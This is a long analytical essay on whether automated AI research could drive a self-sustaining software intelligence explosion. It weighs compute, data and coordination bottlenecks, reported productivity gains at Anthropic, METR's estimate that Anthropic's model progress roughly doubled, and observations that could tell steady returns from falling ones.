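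Davidson's most important argument is that researchers need experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can support twice as many automated researchers and run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. Both inputs to the CES function therefore grow in proportion to software efficiency, so a 1% improvement in software raises research input by 1% whatever σ is. In the worked example, the loop gain would be 3 instead of 1.5, and it would not fall as software improved.

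If only frontier experiments count, the number of experiments stays fixed and the usual ceiling applies. Researchers could raise x by learning to trust smaller tests, but each improvement would lift the ceiling only once. To prevent any fall in returns, x would have to keep growing about as fast as the automated workforce. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what researchers have to test, and the value of σ matters only after that is settled.

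Davidson's view has some historical support. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. But training runs kept growing throughout this period, which may have made new improvements possible, so the period is weak evidence about a laboratory whose training runs have stopped growing.

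Davidson concedes that the ρ = 0 in his earlier work with Eth was probably a little too high, and that compute might become a bottleneck much sooner than he expects. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year. He says it is hard to know whether he disagrees with Epoch about the outcome.

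His best guess is that compute will have little effect until late in the process, because ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 give fairly similar results until labour has grown about 1,000-fold. But in the worked example, the acceleration at ρ = −0.2 ended well before that, when software was only 32 times better.

### Gains that depended on larger training runs

These arguments all concern the chips used to run experiments. The chips used for training could also limit progress if better algorithms work well only in large models.

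Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a model needs each year to reach a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues report that Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that this rate depends on model size. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold.

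Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which ability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 100 and algorithm quality is 50, ability is 5,000. Raising algorithm quality to 100 doubles ability, but raising it further adds nothing until the laboratory uses more training compute. In this case, automated researchers could discover better algorithms that the laboratory lacked the compute to benefit from, and a high σ between labour and experiments would not help.

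Cunningham and colleagues also give a rival explanation, which is that companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models and had little reason to look for methods that make the best of a fixed amount of compute. An automated laboratory that could not get more chips would have a strong reason to look for such methods, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Algorithms have improved at modest scale too. By the same paper's figures, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, though this does not show how many of those improvements people would have found without larger computers.

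Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether algorithmic progress would have been half as fast with training compute held constant. This would halve r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, and Forethought accepts that it could very plausibly block a software explosion. Eth and Davidson estimated r at 0.5 to 2 after adjusting for fixed hardware. Halving r again would put the whole range at or below the threshold of 1, although their adjustment may already include part of the same effect.

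### Elapsed time and coordination

None of the estimates of σ includes elapsed time as an input. The economist Phil Trammell argues in his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* that this omission could change the forecast. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) summarises the argument by contrasting production with research. A company with twice as many workers, machines and buildings can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do everything twice, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery between them.

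Standard growth models partly account for this through λ, the return to parallel effort, but they keep λ constant, so a large enough workforce can still achieve progress at any speed. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

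He proposes that useful research effort at any moment is limited by the scarcer of two things, the effort available and the "parallelization technology" for dividing, coordinating and combining it. Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project, are an example of this technology. Past a certain number of researchers, λ in effect falls to zero until the technology improves.

One reason is that experiments have serial depth, meaning that some computations need the results of earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory pursue more lines of research at once, but shortening any one of them requires faster chips or better methods. A laboratory can't avoid this by running every possible experiment at the start, because there are too many possible models even to store.

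The other reason is coordination. A million automated researchers are useful only if they pursue different plans and learn from each other's results. Copies of an AI system should coordinate more easily than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their records immediately. Trammell expects a large one-time gain when machines take over research. But copies also share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr together. Today's AI teams are much less varied than human ones, though future training could make them more varied.

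What happens after automation then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growing supply of research effort, the standard forecast holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that supply but faster than the technology being researched, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

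This weakens the evidence from past software progress only where r is above 1. An r below 1 still means that fixed chips cannot produce an explosion, but an r above 1 leaves the question open, because the historical figures come from workforces that were probably too small to reach the limit. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, and that almost nobody has studied the limit. He does not claim that the limit will prevent or even delay an explosion. His argument resembles Ord's point about generation time, but adds that research can itself raise the limit.

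### Data

Cunningham and colleagues note that there are hardly any figures for what laboratories spend on data. Nobody can therefore estimate σ for data from spending, and the evidence consists of cases in which developers tried to make up for missing data.

Researchers have been most successful at making up for scarce data when they needed more examples of a familiar kind. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. According to Forethought, reinforcement learning helped maintain the pace of progress when high-quality internet text ran short in 2025.

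Simulated environments can also improve training quality, especially if a computer can check the result. Setting a hard problem and verifying the answer is easier than solving it, so people can build environments that teach a model to outperform them. The startup Mechanize, for example, makes difficult environments out of real-world software.

Research judgement is harder to teach in this way. There is plenty of data on coding but much less on how good researchers decide what to try next, and what a model learns in one environment still transfers poorly to others. Laboratories might have to record their own staff at work, or build environments for most parts of AI research. Forethought accepts that this could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

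Text written by AI often teaches a model less than human text does, and models trained only on synthetic data often do worse than models that also get some human data. This could become a serious problem once automated researchers move beyond what people know. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, discussions and pieces of code. If an AI system invents a successor, there will be only a few papers about it. The AI might then be worse than people at working with the methods it invented, even if it is as good as they are with older ones.

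A related problem arises when training data reaches the level of the best human experts. Developers have improved their data largely by collecting what people already know. For example, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Above the human level, people have no better examples to provide, so AI has to produce them by thinking for longer, which takes compute that is also scarce. Some of the past gains that researchers credit to algorithms may have come from better data. If so, forecasts that extend those gains into a software explosion are too optimistic.

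Forethought still concludes that data will slow an explosion without preventing it, because it expects the handicap to stay the same at every stage. If each step takes 50% longer, steps that were getting shorter will still get shorter. The essay's author would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. This fits the growth model, where a constant handicap slows progress but doesn't change the loop gain.

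The conclusion depends on the handicap being constant. If good training data becomes harder to make as AI gets more capable, the effect is the same as a larger β. In the worked example with steady returns, raising β from 0.33 to 0.53 would lower the loop gain from 1.5 to 0.94, and the acceleration would not sustain itself. Forethought points out that data in many areas has already approached the human level, perhaps without slowing progress. That is mildly reassuring about progress up to this level, but what happens above it is harder to judge because there is much less experience there.

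AI needs job-specific data to learn work outside the laboratory. Forethought expects a software explosion to produce AI that learns a new job from about as much experience as a person needs, or less. It argues that learning methods transfer well even when trained models do not. For example, the AlphaZero learning program mastered both chess and Go, although a model trained on chess cannot play Go. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies may refuse to hand over records that give them a competitive advantage, and staff may resist being replaced. Forethought guesses that AI would nevertheless learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

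## What AI development has shown so far

Some laboratories already use AI for much of their research, and measurements of how much faster they now work are more direct evidence than purchasing data or comparisons with other industries. The gains are largest on single tasks and shrink as the measurements widen to cover a whole company's progress. This pattern may reflect diminishing returns to compensating for bottlenecks, but it could also have other causes.

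### From code to researchers

Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic published these figures days after filing to go public, and nobody outside the company has audited them.

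The amount of code each contributor merges has grown less, though still eightfold. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa estimated how much more research a person gets done when they produce eight times as much code, a factor he calls researcher uplift. The estimate is his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it. He assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI doesn't help with the other half. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between code and other work is 1, eight times the code multiplies the researcher's output by 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

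The answer hardly changes for other values of σ:

| σ between code and other work | Coding speed per hour, relative to before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code and other work are complements, researchers whose coding gets faster will spend the time they save on other work. They produce eight times as much code only if coding becomes extremely fast, which frees nearly all their coding time. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend more of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour produces the same amount of code. In both cases, the uplift is a little under three.

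If σ were 0, every unit of other work would need a fixed amount of code. Even infinitely fast coding would then let researchers at most double their other work, and so at most double their code, which is well short of the eightfold rise. Kwa thinks it reasonable to believe that coding has become less than 23 times faster per hour and that Anthropic's contributors still spend more than 17% of their time on it. If so, σ is at least 0.5. That value is equivalent to ρ = −1, which Jones and Ahmadpoor found for teams in the median field. This is evidence against returns diminishing faster than they would at that value, at least within one person's job.

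The bound is weaker if much of the new code is padding. In an early-2025 METR experiment, open-source developers wrote very roughly 1.83 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI, by Kwa's estimate. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by that factor would leave a 4.4-fold rise. A σ of 0.5 would then require coding to be only about nine times faster, which is easy to believe.

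Researchers may also be writing code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for watching a long-running job. Some may code more because it has become fun. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than code that an expensive experiment depends on. Allowing for this last difference lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7, and also allowing for the padding lowers it to about 2. But if AI makes researchers even 1.3 times as productive at everything other than code, the simple estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. His central guess for coding agents alone is about 2.5.

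Code per person rose unevenly. It was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter, when Mythos Preview arrived, and 8 times in the quarter after that. At σ = 1, the increase from 2.5 to 5.8 times corresponds to researchers getting about one and a half times as much done as in the previous quarter. This is the closest these data come to a step change, but it is small compared with the tenfold jump that Amdahl's law gives for the last step of a ten-step project.

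### From researchers to results

Two studies outside the leading laboratories compared the amount of coding with its results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. A second study, by He et al., found that pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, rose to 2.09 times their baseline, and that reviewing them was now the bottleneck.

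The first result could come from either steady or falling returns. With steady returns (ρ = 0), a 2.8-fold increase in coding produces 1.3 times as many releases if coding has a weight of 25% in making a release. With falling returns (ρ = −1), it produces the same increase in releases if coding used to take 36% of the time. Both shares are plausible. The limit on reviewing looks more like a falling return, because once reviewers are fully occupied, faster coding adds nothing. This limit may last only until AI takes over much of the reviewing too.

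In AI research, the next bottleneck is computing power. Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so a researcher uplift of 2.83 with the same chips speeds up the company's research 1.77 times. This is roughly consistent with what Anthropic wrote about Mythos Preview in April 2026, that AI's effect on its overall progress fell "well short of" a sustained doubling and was mostly on engineering.

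Eight times the code becomes nearly three times the research per person, and then less than twice the progress. In this calculation, the percentage return stays at 0.5 for the first link and 0.55 for the second, however much code the staff write. The same decline across the three numbers would appear in a laboratory that could keep compensating forever, so it does not show that a bottleneck is tightening.

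Anthropic's staff reported larger gains. In a March 2026 survey, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output. Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that this is literally true. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes what that would imply: Anthropic would be equally well off if its technical staff had no AI but worked four hours for every hour they now work, with no loss of quality and no burnout. The extra hours would cover meetings, thinking and writing as well as code.

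Greenblatt's formula gives another reason for doubt. It implies that four times the labour would speed up progress about 2.1 times, but Anthropic said it was well short of a doubling. Either the staff overestimated their gains, or chips limit research more than the formula implies.

Overestimation is the more likely explanation. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had cited in its February risk report. METR's research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. In one study of open-source developers, which Kwa cites, participants believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Some of those developers were new to AI tools, unlike Anthropic's staff, but the study shows that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong.

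### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring Anthropic's overall progress avoids having to ask people how productive they feel. METR attempted this in an assessment published on 5 November 2026. Its team spent eleven weeks inside the company, from 12 August to 29 October, and the work amounted to roughly two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which the team needed mostly for data analysis.

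Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even with access to it, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

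In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on the part of its work that bears most directly on returns to compensation.

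METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to the result, quoted in The Indian Express, the models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8). In one year, the company made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at its historical pace.

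The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in this figure. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, so some reasonable methods give almost no acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR's overall judgement is "around twice", and it would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

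Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports that the benchmarks may exaggerate the real improvement because they consist of tasks whose results are easy to check. It adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. But the figure could be too low for the near future if AI takes over more of the research and speeds it up further.

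The estimate also depends on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express mentions three that finished training between July and October 2026. The technical document for an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, gave an acceleration of 1.7, and the newer models raised this to 1.9. thezvi points out that with public models alone, one can argue that ability jumped once, with Mythos, and then kept rising at the old rate. The internal models make that reading harder to defend. In any case, a step change in the sense used here means that research itself suddenly becomes faster, so scores would keep climbing at a steeper rate after the jump. A single jump in ability does not meet that definition.

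In a later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) looked at evidence from public models. They write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", which is the main difficulty.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny, METR roughly guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Putting Kwa's central guess for researcher uplift through Greenblatt's formula gives almost the same number, but both estimates are rough enough that the close match is partly luck.

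The comparison also omits the contribution of training compute. Growth in compute produced some of the progress before October 2025 and has continued as before, so the rest of progress must have accelerated by more than the total. If software accounted for 46% of earlier progress, the share that Tadepalli uses for METR's time horizon, software progress would have to be about three times as fast as before to double the total rate. AI alone would have to make software progress about 2.6 times as fast, which takes 5.6 times the research labour in Greenblatt's formula. METR's result is thus compatible with a labour uplift anywhere from a little under 3 to more than 5, before allowing for any error in the 1.9.

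Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number in informal Slack polls. Users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae writes that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

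If the twelvefold figure were right, Greenblatt's formula would predict software progress 3.9 times as fast, while METR's findings suggest perhaps 2.6. To close the gap, the return to extra labour would have to be about 0.38 instead of 0.55. If the polls were accurate, that lower return would be a sign that chips are scarce. But the same gap would appear if staff exaggerated their productivity, or if their productivity took time to affect progress. Staff who began using a new model in the autumn had little time to affect the models that finished training then, so their productivity in October should be compared with progress in 2027.

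METR saw no evidence that bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. According to thezvi, it also found no strong diminishing returns. But METR's view of possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and Infobae reports that METR has no confidence in this conclusion.

Either steady returns or the early stage of falling returns would explain what METR saw. In the CES function with equal weights, a laboratory with 2.7 times its original labour progresses 1.64 times as fast at ρ = 0 and 1.56 times as fast at ρ = −0.4. With 5.6 times the labour, the figures are 2.4 and 2.0. At ρ = −0.4, progress can never exceed 5.7 times its original speed, however much labour is added, while at ρ = 0 it has no ceiling. Yet today the two speeds would differ by only 5 to 14%, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

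The result surprised people who had thought carefully about the question. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

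### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

A laboratory can double its pace without a self-sustaining loop. Suppose each 1% improvement in software makes AI better at research, which leads to a further 0.5% improvement, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If the laboratory's staff and chips keep growing, it will eventually progress twice as fast as it would without the feedback. But its loop gain is 0.5, and its progress would slow if the staff and chips stopped growing. METR's doubling happened while the company and its computing power were expanding, so the doubling alone cannot show that the gain has passed 1.

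Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the feedback in September 2026, two months before METR's assessment. Their model is a diagram in which arrows connect quantities that affect each other. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity it points to when the quantity it starts from changes by 1%. One arrow runs directly from the current quality of algorithms to the discovery of new improvements, and represents the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. A longer route runs from better algorithms to more capable AI, and then to faster discovery. Multiplying the elasticities along each route and adding the two results gives the total feedback. Progress accelerates on its own when the total is above 1, which is the same condition as a loop gain above 1.

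To apply this, Cunningham and colleagues measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index and asked how much more productive research has to become with each additional point. An example with invented numbers shows why research productivity must rise by some minimum amount. Suppose raising the index by one point takes 50% better algorithms, and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 1/3. After each point, the same research produces growth that is slower by a factor of 1.5^(1/3), or 1.145, so research must become 14.5% more productive per point to keep growth from slowing.

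They calibrate the minimum return needed for self-sustaining feedback at 15% per point. They roughly estimate, from engineers' reports of their own uplift, that the actual return has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. This implies a loop gain of about 0.6, so the feedback would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. They add that the return has been rising lately and that their model does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

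The 9% is the weakest part of the calculation because it relies on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts. It may also be too high. If experiment compute matters as much as in Greenblatt's formula, a 9% rise in engineers' output raises research input by only about 5%, unless the estimate already allows for this. The 15% is also uncertain because it depends on how fast ideas get harder to find.

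The technology writer Ramez Naam is more pessimistic. He calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain an acceleration. If his measure of strength is the same as the loop gain, the gain is now between 0.1 and 0.2, which would eventually speed up progress by only 11 to 25%. That is hard to reconcile with METR's later finding that AI has probably raised the pace by well over 50%, unless most of the increase was a one-time gain from using AI for tasks it could not do before.

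A one-time gain from a much better tool is quite possible. A company that gives such a tool to all its engineers gets most of the benefit within months, whereas feedback from AI self-improvement takes many rounds to build up. At first, both would look like the same acceleration to an outside observer.

METR's assessment also provides new inputs for the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, and they support different conclusions. The reported uplift doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If the newer model scored five points higher on the index, productivity rose by 15% per point, which is the minimum for a self-sustaining loop. If it scored eight points higher, productivity still rose by 9% per point. Taking the polls at face value, one could therefore conclude that the loop is close to the threshold or already past it.

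The measured pace suggests a lower return. If AI made software progress 2.6 times as fast while Anthropic's models gained 20 points, each point made research about 5% more productive. If they gained only 10 points, the return was about 10%. For a 15% return, the models would have to have gained only about seven points, in a year when the company made two years' worth of progress. These estimates use METR's guess about AI's share and an assumed share for software, so they could easily be off by a factor of two. But they are at least based on what the models could do rather than on how productive their users felt.

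A lower minimum would also bring the threshold closer. If METR was right that strong diminishing returns have not appeared, the difficulty of finding new ideas may be rising more slowly than the calibration assumes. On balance, METR's result makes a fairly strong loop more likely than it seemed in September, and a very weak one less likely. It does not show that the loop can continue without more people and chips.

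Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI might improve quickly at "narrow" abilities, such as optimising the benchmarks that developers use, without improving as much at broader work. It might even get much better at some kinds of algorithmic improvement but not others, and the others would then hold back the self-improvement loop. Anthropic's index covers well-specified tasks, which do not include deciding which research is worth doing.

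### Research judgement

The experiment Salvaggio described tested that ability more directly. Agents worked on two research questions from unpublished papers, so they could not have seen the answers in their training data. They wrote a paper on each question, and the scientists who had done the original work rejected both.

Two papers are a very small sample, and scientists may be harsh judges of work on questions they have already answered their own way. Still, the agents failed at judgement, not engineering, and further attempts did not help. This is the clearest sign so far of steeply falling returns to compensating for people. If more attempts could make up for poor judgement, a machine that works quickly and cheaply could easily succeed by trying many times.

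Better models might succeed where more attempts did not. *TasteVal* found that AI systems have been improving at choosing experiments. Both findings can be true, because copying a model many times also copies its blind spots.

Anthropic's acceleration is compatible with AI having poor judgement, because people there still supply most of the judgement and use AI mainly as an assistant. By the company's own figures, Claude "led" only 26% of its AI research and development in September. If that 26% had taken no time at all and AI had not helped with the rest, Amdahl's formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Most of the gain that METR attributes to AI must therefore have come from work that people still led, if shares of the work roughly match shares of the time.

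Closing the loop in such a laboratory would be abrupt if AI's judgement stayed poor until just before the loop closed, and gradual if it improved along with AI's other abilities. Two rejected papers from mid-2026 are not enough evidence to tell which would happen.

There is even less evidence about returns to compensating for scarce chips, because the leading laboratories have never had to work with a fixed supply. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year. In Greenblatt's formula, this growth would raise research input about 1.6-fold a year even if AI gave researchers no help. He calculates that if compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, AI research would go about five times as fast. More than half of that increase, in proportional terms, would come from the additional chips, which would not be available in a software intelligence explosion.

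## Observations that would tell the cases apart

Leading laboratories have been adding AI labour and chips at the same time, so to tell steady returns from falling ones, researchers need cases in which one input grows much faster than the other, or experiments that vary the inputs.

### Why an early acceleration settles little

In the worked loop example, all three laboratories speed up at first. Growth peaks after 1.6 units of time at ρ = −0.4 and after 2.9 units at ρ = −0.2, while at ρ = 0 it keeps rising. If software is improving threefold a year when the loop closes, the peaks come about 17 and 31 months later. By the earlier peak, software has improved 5.7-fold at ρ = −0.4 and 6.2-fold at ρ = 0. Current measures of software quality are too rough to detect that difference.

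An acceleration can also fade for reasons unrelated to chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of a training run, and AI can improve only one. Progress on that process may speed up further progress for a while, but even if its cost falls to zero, the run still costs half as much as before. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast.

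Fitting curves to past progress has the same difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, by how well they predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. But several curves that keep accelerating also did well on individual measures.

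### Six observations

The six observations below would say more than the speed of progress alone.

| Observation | If returns fall | If returns are steady | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress against AI research labour over several model generations | Each doubling of labour helps by a smaller percentage | Each doubling helps by about the same percentage | Growth in chips, gains limited to benchmarks |
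| Speed-up of the whole company against that of single steps, as AI takes over more steps | The company lags far behind until the last steps, then jumps | The company speeds up by a similar factor with each step | Staff moving to the new bottleneck |
| Experiment compute's share of research spending as AI labour gets cheaper | It rises | It stays level if σ is 1 and falls if σ is higher | Counting the chips that run AI researchers, chip shortages |
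| Output of teams with random amounts of compute and AI labour | Extra labour helps chip-rich teams more | Extra labour helps all teams by the same percentage if σ is 1 | Tasks too small or too short to resemble real research |
| Progress of laboratories that are short of chips | Beyond some point, extra effort cannot make up for the shortage | Enough extra effort can make up for it | Copying from the leaders, unreported chips |
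| Whether results from small experiments hold at large scale | Good ideas often look bad in small tests, or the reverse | Small tests keep picking the right ideas | Testing over too narrow a range of sizes |

### Trends inside a laboratory

Suppose AI does all the research with a fixed stock of chips. Researchers could plot the growth rate of software against the amount of AI labour on logarithmic axes. The slope is λs − β. Harder ideas make the line flatter but don't bend it as long as β is constant, so a downward bend suggests s is falling. In the worked example, the slope stays at 0.17 when ρ = 0, but when ρ = −0.2 it starts at 0.17 and reaches zero once labour has grown 32-fold.

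Growth in chips can hide the difference between ρ = 0 and ρ = −0.4. With fixed chips, a laboratory that increases its labour ninefold gets about 26% more research input at ρ = 0 than at ρ = −0.4. If its chips triple over the same period, as Kwa estimates they do every year, the gap shrinks to 6%. Even with fixed chips, labour would have to grow about 17-fold for the gap to equal the distance between METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration and the top of its confidence interval.

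Whether an acceleration appears also depends on the measure. The three measures on which Epoch AI found one emphasize mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in its trend would have been hard to detect.

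*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking the compute needed to reach a given score. This is closer to the quantity in the growth model, but it can miss a ceiling on performance. The compute needed to reach 50% on a test could keep falling while the best possible score stayed at 75%. Better data or larger training runs could also cause the fall, which would then be weak evidence about research labour.

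Comparing speedups at single steps with the speedup of the whole company mainly tests the returns to compensating for people. Suppose AI does five of a project's ten steps, and goes from being 10 times as fast as people at those steps to 100 times as fast. At ρ = −1 the whole project speeds up by only another 9%, but at ρ = 0 it becomes more than three times faster. This difference is large enough to detect even with considerable measurement error.

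But a company will also move people to the steps that AI cannot do, as in Jones's model. This makes falling returns look steadier until few people are left to move. Chan and colleagues propose software that records how researchers divide their time, which would show whether this was happening. Headcount is a poor guide because the remaining human work becomes more valuable before full automation, so companies may hire more people to do it.

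Budgets are the most direct source of evidence about s. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research input rises when the company uses 1% more of that input. Labour's share, counting people and AI together, is then s. Suppose labour and experiment compute start with equal shares and labour becomes ten times cheaper. Compute's share rises to 66% at ρ = −0.4 and 59% at ρ = −0.2, stays at 50% at ρ = 0, and falls to 24% if σ is 1.5.

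The accounts have to separate the chips that run experiments from the chips that run AI researchers. Otherwise compute's share will rise whenever machines replace people, even if experiments are not a bottleneck. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. The AI may have been replacing experiments, which would suggest the two are substitutes, or it may have been taking over work that people used to do. Companies that can't get all the chips they want also can't freely choose the cheapest mix, so their spending is weaker evidence.

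### Random budgets

An experiment can avoid many of these problems. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each research team gets. With equal weights and ρ = 0, ten times the labour would multiply every team's research input by 3.2. At ρ = −0.4, it would multiply the input of a team with little compute by 2.4 and that of a team with ten times as much compute by 4.1.

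The amounts have to be assigned at random because successful teams tend to attract more resources. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark study of AI coding agents, found that runs that used more of their compute budget scored higher, even with the same agent and model (a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs). But an agent may search for longer because its search is going well. The correlation was only 0.12 among runs that used more than three quarters of the budget. This could be a sign of diminishing returns, but correlations also weaken when all the runs in a sample use similar amounts of compute.

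Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the full experiment would be expensive. A cheaper version would replace human labour with AI labour, which would also make it easy to vary the workforce a hundredfold. In *TasteVal*, an AI researcher directs a separate coding agent and has 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, spread over at most 120 hours. An experiment with five levels of labour, five of compute and 20 runs of each combination would need about 20,000 chip-hours if the runs averaged 40 chip-hours each, as in *TasteVal*. A thousand chips could supply that in less than a day of computing, not counting the chips that run the AI researchers.

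*AIRA_2* (2026) fitted a formula for how the performance of AI research agents depends on their number and the time they have, then used it to find the best way to split a fixed budget of chip-hours between the two. Doubling the budget calls for about 1.4 times as many agents, each working about 1.4 times as long. This is useful evidence about elapsed time, but it does not separate labour from chips, because each added agent comes with its own computing power. The formula also assumes that the percentage gain from more agents shrinks as their number grows, so its good fit is only weak evidence that this is true.

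The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If the inputs are complements, doubling both should produce a larger gain than the two separate gains multiplied together. But at ρ = −0.4, the separate gains multiply to 1.9 and doubling both gives 2, and few managers could estimate progress accurately enough to detect that difference. Asking about tenfold increases would widen the gap to 6 against 10, but no manager has experience of such a change. The survey would probably provide better evidence about how much compute matters today than about whether returns will fall.

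### Laboratories short of chips

The closest thing to a large experiment so far is the American export controls on chips. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. In principle, comparing Chinese and American laboratories is very informative, because the labour needed to make up for missing chips depends heavily on ρ. With equal weights on chips and labour, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's chips needs ten times the rival's research labour to match its pace at ρ = 0, and about 80 times at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = −0.4, no amount of labour would take it past 57% of the rival's pace.

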